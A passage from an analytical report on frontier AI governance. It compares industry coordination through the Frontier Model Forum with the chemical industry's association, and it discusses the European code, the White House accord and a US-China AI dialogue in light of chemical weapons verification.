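The chemical industry settled most of its terms through the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. These six companies have made different choices about nearly everything in this section. Meta refused to sign the European code that the other five signed, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord that the other four signed.

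Their division might be a sign of weakness. The five firms in the earlier example got much milder inspections by refusing together, and separate deals like OpenAI's offer of access to the Commission make joint refusal harder. But the companies had little to resist in 2025 and 2026, and an association has no reason to organise a joint refusal of a voluntary code that each member can decline with little or no consequence. The companies might behave quite differently if a government proposed permanent inspectors.

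An association would also have less to offer frontier developers than it offered a chemical company. A plant with 80 employees needed someone to read the treaty for it. Google and Microsoft can do this themselves, and each can get a meeting with a commissioner or a president. But they can't set common standards or a shared pace of development alone. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have begun to press for both. Competitors who agree to slow down together may breach competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

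Some collective bodies have grown out of the agreements. Signatories of the European code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The signers of the White House accord promised to meet regularly to develop standards, without an official as chair. Both bodies exclude companies that did not sign. This may hurt Meta, which refused the European code, more than the extra paperwork does, because its competitors now help the regulator settle what the code means in practice.

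### The dialogue with China

A treaty on AI would have to cover both China and the United States, and the two governments have begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

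The announced terms do not cover verification. Neither side has undertaken to declare its data centres or training runs, and nobody would inspect them. This is unsurprising in a dialogue a few months old, since chemical weapons talks also went on for years before anyone settled how inspectors should behave in factories. An incident channel could still help prepare for verification, because each government would need a way to find out quickly what its own companies' models had done. Virkkunen's experience suggests that finding this out is difficult.

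European officials are pursuing a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Uuk reports that they hope a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. If the United States and China agreed to exchange declarations, the American government would first have to collect them from companies. Under the CWC, each member state has a national authority that gathers companies' declarations and passes them on. The White House accord would not give the government declarations to exchange, because the auditors' reports go only to the companies' own boards.
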